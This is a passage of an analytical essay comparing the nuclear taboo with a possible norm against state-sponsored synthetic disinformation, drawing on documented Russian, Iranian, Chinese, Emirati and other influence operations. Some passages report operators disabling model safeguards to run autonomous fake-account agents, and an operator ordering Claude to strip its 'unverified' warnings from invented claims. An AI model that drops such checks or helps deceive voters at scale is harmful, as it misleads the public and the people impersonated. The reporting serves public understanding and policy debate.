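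Fallout from nuclear tests then gave the movement a grievance that affected people at home. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk products. The first American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 frightened many more people. Protesters sailed into test zones, the physician Albert Schweitzer appealed on the radio for an end to testing, and church groups, scientists and housewives joined the campaign. These campaigners taught the public to see the bomb less as a very large explosive and more as something insidious, like the poisons that people already loathed. By the mid-1950s most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders did.

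Eisenhower's government resisted the taboo. Its official policy from October 1953 was to treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and Dulles spent years telling audiences that the distinction between nuclear and conventional arms was false. Western governments monitored peace groups and spread pro-nuclear propaganda, some of which they knew to be untrue. These efforts failed, and in 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world, and half of American opinion, opposed their policy. That year the nuclear powers suspended testing, and in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere.

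By 1961 there were enough non-aligned countries to win votes in the UN General Assembly, and from then on they passed resolutions equating the use of nuclear weapons with crimes against humanity. The nuclear powers had to keep explaining why they opposed them, and they began to accept limits. The United States accepted its first legal restriction on using nuclear weapons in 1967, when it joined the nuclear-free zone in Latin America. In 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use the weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the bomb from spreading.

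Countries without the bomb had the most to gain from a nuclear taboo, because they could not retaliate in kind. But their success in promoting one was far from certain. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed differently, or not at all.

### Deterrence or tradition?

Deterrence, the usual explanation for non-use, fits the two superpowers well after the late 1950s, when each could destroy the other and both knew it. It is a poor explanation for why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan, or why Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands in 1982, without using nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also failed to deter several countries that lacked them. China attacked American troops in 1950, Argentina seized British territory, and Iraq fired on American forces in 1991. Perhaps these countries expected nuclear powers not to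 use the weapons, which would itself be evidence of a norm.

A subtler rival explanation is that non-use is a tradition that states keep up out of prudence. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that the line between nuclear and other weapons was real because people believed in it, even though Dulles thought it artificial. Such a line works as a convention, a stopping point that everyone can recognise without negotiation. The political scientists T. V. Paul and Scott Sagan also prefer the word "tradition". According to the summary of their view in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), states treat nuclear weapons as different by habit, and leaders know that breaking the habit would have serious consequences. A president might hold back simply because using the bomb would make it easier for somebody else to use one later.

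The two accounts differ over what would happen after a violation. States that hold back to avoid setting a precedent lose that reason once somebody sets it, but people may go on condemning an act they think shameful, as most governments did after the chemical attack on Ghouta. No state has broken the nuclear taboo, so this difference is untested. The archives favour Tannenwald's account for the early years. She found little worry about precedent before the spread of nuclear weapons became an issue in the early 1960s, and Eisenhower and Dulles talked far more about moral disapproval. For later decades the two motives are hard to separate, and many officials probably had both.

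### What the surveys found

If leaders hold back from using nuclear weapons because they fear public outrage, it matters whether the public would be outraged. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this on Americans with a story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria, told in versions that varied how much better a nuclear strike would work than a conventional one. Support for the nuclear strike rose to 55.7 per cent in the second version and 77.2 per cent in the third, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. In another experiment, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy the laboratory but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, against 100 for the conventional strike. Still, 39 per cent preferred it, and 52 per cent said they would approve of it afterwards. Those who objected mostly feared setting a precedent that other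 countries might use against America, a concern that fits Paul's tradition rather than Tannenwald's taboo.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans a modern version of Truman's choice in 2015. The United States could continue a ground invasion of Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six per cent preferred the bomb. When they raised the civilian toll to two million, 60 per cent still said they would approve of the bombing, Sagan told Stanford News (2017).

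Another group in the same study read about an air strike that also killed 100,000 people, but with conventional weapons. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 67 per cent of this group preferred the strike to the invasion. The gap between 67 and 56 per cent roughly measures how much Americans minded that the bomb was nuclear. It made some difference to them, but a small one for something that people call a taboo. The study's results are even more discouraging for the norm against killing civilians.

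Opinion about the actual bombing of Hiroshima has changed much more. In 1945, 22.7 per cent of Americans wished that Truman had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender, and by 2015 only 2.9 per cent did, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. People may find it easier to regret an old bombing than to oppose a new one that would save their own soldiers.

Later studies are more mixed. Goddard and Larkin report that similar surveys found support for nuclear use in Britain, France and Israel, but that Russians in another experiment would not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with changes that brought in the laws of war, they found that legal and ethical norms did restrain people. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's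 security research centre CISAC, describes how opinion shifts with the arguments people see in press reports. American officers and strategists surveyed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine were much more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, and presidents listen to them.

The newest experiments are less reassuring. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, found that common mental shortcuts increased support for a nuclear strike. These include judging by gut feeling and not feeling proportionally more sympathy as the number of victims grows. The effect was strongest among people more inclined to punish. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected American deaths rose.

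Goddard and Larkin think the question behind most of this research is too crude. It sets "rational" motives against "normative" ones, although each label covers more than one mechanism. Deterrence may work because nuclear war would do unbearable damage, or because the enemy's threat to fight one is credible, and a change in weapons can weaken one reason while strengthening the other. People's moral objection may be to nuclear weapons as such or only to killing civilians with them. Survey researchers have mostly distinguished between these two objections, but have ignored how people set competing norms against each other.

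Precise, low-yield warheads would greatly weaken objections based on civilian deaths, but people who think nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves would object just as much. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target, while the Minuteman III missile carries 300 kilotons and may miss by 120 metres or more. One estimate is that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minutemen, but perhaps as few as 700 with precision weapons.

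### Threats and treaties

The taboo is also under strain in practice. Since 2022 Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Ukraine. Almost every nuclear state is modernising its weapons, and China is enlarging its arsenal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 after its only permitted extension. But a global network of activists helped win the support of 122 states for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Both efforts to strengthen the norm and reliance on nuclear threats have increased over the past generation.

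Putin has threatened to use nuclear weapons but has not used them, which either deterrence or a taboo could explain. The taboo also gives his threats some of their force, since people would be less alarmed if they saw nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons. In 2005 Tannenwald listed reliance on nuclear threats among the things that could weaken the taboo, along with new "mini-nukes" that blur the line between nuclear and conventional arms.

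### A line that anyone can see

The line between nuclear and conventional weapons has strongly influenced officials' decisions. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the Pentagon, tried to interest State Department planners in unusual nuclear weapon designs. In one, a nuclear explosion high over the battlefield would only propel conventional weapons at the enemy. In another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners rejected them all. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, regardless of the type or place of the explosion.

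People had to defend this simplicity against sensible-sounding exceptions. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep "peaceful nuclear explosions" for industrial purposes. According to Schelling, the decisive argument against them was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. A decade later protesters helped stop the neutron bomb, which killed mainly by radiation and caused less blast damage. It was not much crueller than the warheads the United States already had, but it looked more usable.

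Because the rule had no exceptions for size or purpose, it was easy to explain to people who knew nothing about weapons, and campaigners could demand it without negotiating details. It left no room for an argument like Germany's in 1915, that releasing gas from cylinders did not break the rules. Inspectors were not needed to tell whether a state had complied, since nobody could explode a nuclear weapon over a city or an army and deny that the attack was nuclear. Each year without a nuclear attack also added to a record of compliance that the tradition could build on.

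The same visibility makes the taboo brittle. Tannenwald points out that a society can have a strong taboo on incest even though people break it in secret, but a nuclear attack would be a public event among a small number of states, with few ways to contain the damage to the norm. Yet visibility has also restrained people who had no moral objection of their own, in both peacetime and war. Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret, and Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have held back from using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam if he could have kept that secret too.

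## How do states use synthetic media now, and does it work?

A government that spreads synthetic disinformation can usually hide its role, unlike one that launches a nuclear strike. Several governments now spread it routinely. Outsiders learn about these operations mainly from researchers who follow particular networks and from AI companies, whose staff sometimes watch an operation take shape. Neither group sees everything, but they have published enough since 2025 to show what a norm would have to stop and to raise doubts about whether the operations are worth the money.

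### Storm-1516 and the American midterms

The best-documented network is a Russian group that Microsoft labelled Storm-1516. Late in 2023 Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, noticed new YouTube channels carrying videos of supposed whistleblowers alleging Ukrainian corruption. The videos had a similar look and script, and the same accounts repeatedly promoted them. The group grew out of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, according to *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an article by the advocacy outlet YAC News that draws on official findings.

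The evidence linking Storm-1516 to the Russian state is much stronger than it was for the Zelensky video. In December 2024 the US Treasury found that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news websites. A year later Britain imposed sanctions on the same think tank for coordinating support for Storm-1516.

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified 77 operations by the Storm-1516 network between August 2023 and March 2025. It counted 35 that attacked the Ukrainian leadership and about 20 that targeted European or American elections, according to YAC News. Typically, a fake witness tells a story, websites posing as news outlets repeat it, and Russian state media or embassies then spread it. VIGINUM thinks the network wants to weaken European support for aid to Ukraine, according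 to EDMO. One of its stories claimed that Ukraine was recruiting members of the Islamic State. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) analyzes a database kept by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. It reports that by 2025 covert operations had overtaken Russia's official media as the largest source of false claims about the war, with Storm-1516 the most prominent.

Some of these stories spread widely. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that JD Vance repeated one of the network's inventions, and mentions a fake BBC report about Zelensky and a stolen Cézanne. Many of the fakes need no AI. Storm-1516 has repeatedly hired actors, including West African migrants living in St Petersburg, so a rule against synthetic disinformation would cover only part of this network's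 work.

The network used AI in the run-up to the midterm elections of November 2026. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, seemed to accuse him of misconduct. The pupil is real and says the accusation is false. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, judged the video very likely a deepfake and connected it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people watched it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In the same fortnight, the network smeared Democratic candidates in Ohio and Maine by dubbing synthetic voices over genuine local news broadcasts, much as somebody had done to Kirsty Coventry's press conference.

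The accusation in the Talarico video also spread through AI tools. NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating it the next morning to people who asked about it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and once directed the US government's centre on foreign influence, doubts that Storm-1516 necessarily planned this. When a false claim is new, no reliable source has written about it yet, so a chatbot that searches for information finds mostly the lie. Search engines have had the same problem for years.

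In mid-October, people familiar with US intelligence described Russia as the most aggressive foreign power online around the midterms, with China and Iran also active. Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that it was unclear at that point whether any of them was using chatbots to plan operations against the vote.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic saw

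OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ban accounts that they link to covert influence operations and publish reports on the more notable ones. Both companies rate the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A category one operation stays within one community on one platform. A category three operation has spread to several platforms and may have reached some genuine users, and a category four operation has usually got into established media. Category six is for operations that lead to a policy change or some other concrete result. The scale measures how far a message travelled, not whether anyone believed it.

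OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russians worked in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a supposed research institute through an invented woman named Mia Clark, and recruited local people who did real research without knowing they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

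The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their boss. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes their most successful deception, which needed little more than a fake email address. Posing as an education authority in Lima, they told schools to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Peruvian and Polish newspapers picked up the story, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation category five, higher than any other it had disrupted, but warned that the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

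The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States to editors. They used ChatGPT to polish the prose and draft the pitches. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. A reporter traced one of the articles, on a revolt in the Israeli parliament, to the magazine *International Policy Digest*, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. The operators also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which hardly anybody read. OpenAI rated the articles four and the comments two. It could not identify the people involved, who behaved like a commercial firm working for a client.

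Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations. The company connects four of them to governments or state institutions. Commercial firms, domestic political operators and an Iranian opposition movement in exile ran the other five.

The operation with the widest reach was in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Wagner mercenary group set up in 2017. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and had Claude draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which would have invited the security forces to act against them. Anthropic connected the operator to Politology,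 Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service probably took over in late 2023.

OpenAI suspects the same organisation, Politology, of being behind an operation in Latin America. Two companies looking at different models have therefore linked the two Russian operations they rated highest to one organisation. Their findings may not be fully independent, since both can read the same published investigations of Wagner, but Politology looks like a good example of a proxy that any serious rule would have to cover.

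Four more accounts served Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles, and spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. In one state-media case, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. That instruction is unusually good evidence of intent, though it proves only that the operator did not care whether the claims were true.

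Anthropic linked another operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner. The operator ran about 300 fake accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human-rights reports. It also wrote testimony for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council, taking care that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Other files profiled UN investigators who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan.

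Some operations are smaller. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the institute's Telegram channels had perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and most of its posts drew few views.

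| Operation | Who ran it | Who attributed it | What AI did | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Russians, with suspected links to Politology | OpenAI | Internal reports, some fake leaks and audio scripts | 5 |
| Central African Republic | A Russian linked to Politology | Anthropic | Radio scripts, contracts, forged documents | 4 |
| Fake journalists | Unidentified operators in Iran | OpenAI | Editing articles, drafting pitches, writing comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
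| "Soft war" campaigns | Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Anthropic | Manuals, personas, posts in several languages | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Emirati officials | Anthropic | Testimony, dossiers, a persona | 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | OpenAI | Promotion of a sham think tank | Low 3 |

OpenAI published its first five cases of this kind in May 2024, and none rated above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The table gives little evidence that AI has since made state lies much more effective. The operations that got furthest had a radio station, a network of local employees or a way to get into real newspapers, and AI helped with the paperwork and the English. OpenAI said its two October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

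Operations that relied more on AI-generated visuals did worse. OpenAI (2025) revisited a Russian-origin network with a synthetic newsreader, "Newstop Africa". Its fifty YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them or that journalists had cited them. The network's main X account had 172 followers.

Chinese operators appear in these reports too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that it refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on a much larger effort against critics at home and abroad. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese,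 that had taken up American arguments about AI. OpenAI found no evidence that one of the campaigns, about data centres, spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

### Campaigns that nearly run themselves

A company can see only what people do with its own models, so an operator who wants to avoid monitoring can use a different one. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (New York Times, September 2026), Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported that operators had done this with Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. The operators used the models to run agents, which are programs that can operate other software and complete tasks with little supervision. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would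 normally make a model refuse.

US intelligence and outside security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. Much of this attribution relies on anonymous American officials, who have an interest in exposing China and Iran but less in embarrassing Israel. The campaigns were crude, but American officials worried more about the method, because AI agents had handled every stage, from opening the accounts to coordinating their posts.

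Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms. According to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, IntelEye's agents ran roughly 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. Co-founder Maor Sellek called this defensive research into how people could misuse such models, and said the agents had not been very good at boosting engagement. Even if the research was a cover story, the norm would apply to IntelEye only if it had acted for a state, and the accounts' audience appears to have been Israeli.

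China also has firms that specialise in this work. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents from one of them, GoLaxy, which seems to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Leaks like this are useful because they reveal operations that no American AI company could have noticed.

### The war with Iran

The American and Israeli attacks of February 2026 gave Iran a new reason to use AI, and it has done so both openly, as with the mocking videos, and covertly. A norm would forbid only the covert material. Recorded Future (2026), a company that studies cyber threats, reports that Iran has used AI to exaggerate its military successes and fabricate shows of support for the regime, and has spread the results through fake accounts. Governments have always exaggerated their victories in war, so the change is mostly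 that AI gives them better images.

The three Iranian accounts that Anthropic banned show more planning. Each belonged to someone working in or for a named propaganda institution, and the users spoke of a "soft war" to shape opinion at home and abroad. In one campaign during the war, an operator attributed false claims to American think tanks, including Brookings and RAND, presumably because foreign readers trust them more than they trust Tehran. The same operator wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesman.

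Much of this material never left Iran. Anthropic found it on channels sympathetic to the Guards on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service whose users mostly read Persian. The accounts planned versions in twenty languages and had six working. The fake journalists who sent plain articles to foreign editors reached more people outside Iran, and their output rose after the war began.

### Democracies

Democratic governments have shown interest too. By 2023 US Special Operations Command had put next-generation deepfakes on a public list of technologies it wanted for influence operations. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle 2025) describes a later document in which the United States sought machine-learning tools to run AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas and "suppress dissenting arguments". Both documents concern what officials hoped to buy, and neither is evidence that American forces have deceived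 anyone with a deepfake. Propaganda also need not be false. Still, a foreign diplomat could reasonably ask why the United States wants these tools if it intends to condemn their use.

*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026), a newsletter on digital deception, describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a sham American think tank created by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, none with a named author, apparently so that search engines and AI assistants would pick them up. If the reports were mostly accurate, the institute would fall outside the definition of synthetic disinformation, because only the publisher was fake. A government could influence opinion considerably by publishing true or arguable claims under false names.

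There is less public evidence of democracies using synthetic media than of Russia or Iran doing so. Some of this difference surely reflects actual use, but some may reflect where investigators look, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that share their findings with the authorities, and the intelligence officials who brief the New York Times are also American.

### Output, reach and belief

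There is good evidence that AI helps propagandists make more material, mixed evidence that it helps them reach more people, and poor evidence that it helps them change what those people think.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares articles from a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it started using generative AI. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. The study covers only one site, and other things may have changed there at the same time.

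According to *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika study (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), researchers had expected AI to make deception more sophisticated, especially around elections. The study instead found gains in speed and scale, and its subtitle calls the product "AI slop". One French advertising agency that Anthropic caught had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but hardly anyone seems to have read them.

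Linvill and Warren have the best measurement of reach. They studied 11 Storm-1516 stories about Zelensky's supposed extravagance, spread over a year and a half, each containing a distinctive word. For a fake story about his wife spending a million dollars on jewellery, the word was "Cartier". They measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained each story's word, before and after the story appeared. Linvill explained in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that the share rose from practically zero to an average of about 8 per cent in the week after a story came out, a result he thinks any marketing company would be proud of.

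The eight per cent figure is striking but needs care, because posts that debunk or mock the Cartier story also contain the word "Cartier". The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have drawn more attention than others. Many Storm-1516 fakes use actors or plain text, so the result is evidence about whether organised lying gets attention, but it doesn't show how much of that attention is due to AI.

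Linvill would probably reply that the first worry misses the point. He argues that Russia mostly wants to change what people talk about, and that this can matter as much as changing their minds. Politicians judge public opinion partly from what they see online, so a senator who keeps reading about Zelensky's yachts may decide that voters have turned against aid. This is plausible, but the study measured what people talked about and did not test whether it influenced politicians.

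Persuasion is harder to study outside a laboratory. In February 2026 David Rand, a psychologist at Cornell, discussed research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Chatbots can also lastingly weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories by arguing from evidence. These results may overstate how persuasive covert operations are, because people in the experiments hold a conversation with the AI, while most targets of a covert operation see a post for only a second or two.

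One operation in Anthropic's report resembled the laboratory experiments more closely than the others did. Members of the exiled Iranian opposition had an AI agent imitate a real activist and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who were apparently unaware of the imitation. If states did this widely, the experiments would be a much better guide to the danger. There are few public examples so far, and Anthropic did not attribute this one to a state.

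The effect of synthetic media is hardest to measure in real elections. Researchers could not tell from a million views of the Talarico video how many viewers could vote in Texas, how many believed it, or how many of those believers had ever considered voting for Talarico. Linvill describes Storm-1516 as placing stories in communities that already want them to be true. This helps the stories spread but is a poor way to win over opponents, although a smear might still persuade a party's own supporters to turn out or the other side's to stay at home. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, reviewed the field in October 2026 and judged that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

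### Harm without persuasion

Some of the harm doesn't depend on persuading the public. Talarico's former pupil lost control of their face and name in front of hundreds of thousands of strangers. Schools in Lima received instructions falsely attributed to an authority. If Claude had agreed to name militants in the Central African Republic, the people on the list might have been arrested or worse, whatever the radio audience thought. These harms have identifiable victims, whom campaigners can point to even if researchers can never measure the effect on votes.

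The larger harms are mostly unknown. Nobody has a figure for the harm from synthetic disinformation comparable to the 1.29 million gas casualties of the First World War. A single fake seldom persuades many people, but a steady supply over ten years might, and a study that follows one story for a week cannot detect that effect. The operations that nobody caught were probably better run, so the published cases may make the practice look clumsier than it is. The United States has also been cutting back its efforts to detect and expose foreign influence campaigns, which will leave researchers knowing even less.

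Governments that pay for the operations may know even less. OpenAI found that Russian and Iranian operators used misleading methods to exaggerate their results. Anthropic shut down a Turkish firm's platform that targeted Malaysian voters. The firm could set how many artificial views each politician's posts would receive, and the platform's dashboards then recorded figures in the millions. Clients who see those numbers have reason to think that fakes work and to order more.

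## Is there a moral revulsion to build on, and who would lead it?

The campaigners who made gas and nuclear weapons shameful could point to injured people. After the First World War many soldiers came home visibly wounded, and HistoryNet describes how the political fight over gas kept images of burns and blisters in front of the public. General John Pershing, who had led the American forces in Europe, also wanted chemical warfare abolished "as abhorrent to civilization", according to The New York Review of Books. Synthetic disinformation has victims too, but it has produced no pictures like those, so a campaign against it would need another source of moral force.

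### What makes a practice easy to condemn

One idea that Finnemore and Sikkink review comes from Sikkink's work with another political scientist, Margaret Keck. Keck and Sikkink argued that norms spread best across cultures when they protect innocent or vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if few steps separate the act from the injury. This helps explain why the campaign against slavery succeeded while the campaign against alcohol, which many of the same people organised, did not. Norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger once people learned that alcohol could damage an unborn child and smoke could harm bystanders.

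Gas fits this pattern almost perfectly, but synthetic disinformation fits it badly. To cause harm, a video has to change some viewers' opinions, those opinions have to change some votes or weaken a government's nerve, and the new policy then has to hurt somebody. Researchers struggle to show even the first step. A few lies could cause harm faster, such as a fake surrender order or the list of militants that Claude refused to write. Campaigners would want cases like these, but they are rare among publicly reported operations.

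Deceiving an enemy also has a much better reputation than poisoning one. The laws of war allow ruses, governments pay spies to lie, and the Allied officers who misled Hitler about the D-Day landings are heroes in most accounts of the war. Anyone who called state deception monstrous would have to explain why those officers were different.

Scholars disagree about why people loathe poison in particular. According to *Poison weapons taboo*, the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum suggested that humans may have inherited an aversion to toxic substances because it helped their ancestors survive, whereas Price thinks people in authority constructed the taboo. If Mandelbaum is right, opponents of deepfakes have no comparable inherited aversion to build on.

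Moon traces part of the stigma to the association of poison with treachery. A deepfake also depends on treachery, since it uses a trusted person's face and hides its maker. This comparison is probably the best moral argument campaigners have, but it is incomplete, because poisoning killed people and armies have long tolerated tricks that did not.

Revulsion can also develop over time. Most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima, yet by the mid-1950s most opposed using nuclear weapons first. Campaigners even stigmatised laser weapons designed to blind, which had hardly hurt anyone, and governments banned them in 1995. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) explains how that happened.

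When diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, they treated them as one of several weapons of the future, which made them seem less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland took up the case against them in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross joined in 1989. By then, opponents were treating the lasers as a separate issue. The weapon was unfamiliar, but everybody could imagine being blind. To answer the argument that blinding a soldier is better than killing one, opponents emphasized how painful and permanent the injury was, how much people fear losing their sight, and what it would cost to care for blinded veterans.

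The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent with two weaknesses. Governments gave up little because they saw little military need for the lasers, while many governments evidently think covert influence is worth paying for. Being fooled is also harder to dread than being blind, because a person deceived by a fake doesn't notice.

### Deny, excuse or display

If governments were ashamed of using synthetic media, their behavior when caught should show it. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that Iraq's refusal to admit gassing Iranian troops helped mark the use of gas as aberrant. Silence from Moscow or Tehran is much weaker evidence of shame, because a covert fake works only if its real author stays hidden.

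Iran is a useful case because it has used AI media both openly, from official embassy accounts, and covertly during the same war. Before the war, its embassies mostly posted dry items about trade delegations and farming programmes, according to To Vima's *How Iran is gaining ground in the information war*. In April 2026, the embassy in New Zealand instead answered an American threat with an AI-generated image of President Trump as a caveman cowering before a Persian king, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's NZ embassy fires back at Trump 'stone age' taunt* (2026). The embassy in Tajikistan posted a video in which Jesus strikes Trump down into hell. It had 23.4 million views in just over two days, according to *'Slopaganda'* from EBU Spotlight, which is run by a network of European public broadcasters.

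Iranian officials were less open about whom they paid. Explosive Media, which makes popular videos with Lego-style figures, had described itself as "fully independent", but one of its creators then told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. When YouTube banned the account, a foreign ministry spokesman complained that the company had shut down an independent channel.

Iran's government and its supporters hid the money and the fake journalists but not the AI. The simplest explanation is tactical, since mockery works even when people know who made it, while a forged news article does not. If this record shows any embarrassment, it is about secret sponsorship, which is a problem for a norm that would single out AI.

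The White House has posted something closer to a forgery. In January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in Minnesota. The homeland security secretary posted a photograph of the arrest, and the official White House account then posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong weeping. She looked calm in the original, according to the OECD's AI incident entry *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Image, Sparking Misinformation Controversy* (2026). NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* noted that the fake was highly realistic and had no label or watermark.

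Officials neither denied altering the photograph nor apologised. "The memes will continue," wrote Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, and a colleague mocked the critics. *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes David Rand, a Cornell researcher, who thought officials called the picture a meme to pass it off as a joke and avoid criticism for manipulated media. If Rand is right, they did offer an excuse of a sort, though a very weak one, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's test that would be a faint sign of a norm.

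The altered photograph was aimed at Americans, so a norm against deceiving foreigners would not cover it, but it still matters abroad. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Huamani that such posts give other powerful people permission to share unlabelled synthetic content. By April, Iranian embassies were imitating Trump's style of posting. An American diplomat who condemned other governments' fakes would have to expect questions about the photograph.

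### What the public thinks

Americans object to this kind of content much more than their government does. In early February 2026, soon after the Levy Armstrong picture appeared, YouGov asked 2,255 adults about 40 things a president might do. YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) reports that 74 per cent thought it unacceptable to post AI-altered content about real events, and 10 per cent thought it acceptable. This tied with withholding disaster aid for political reasons and banning books from libraries as the most condemned action on the list. Fewer people, 65 per cent, thought it unacceptable to threaten to use force to expand American territory.

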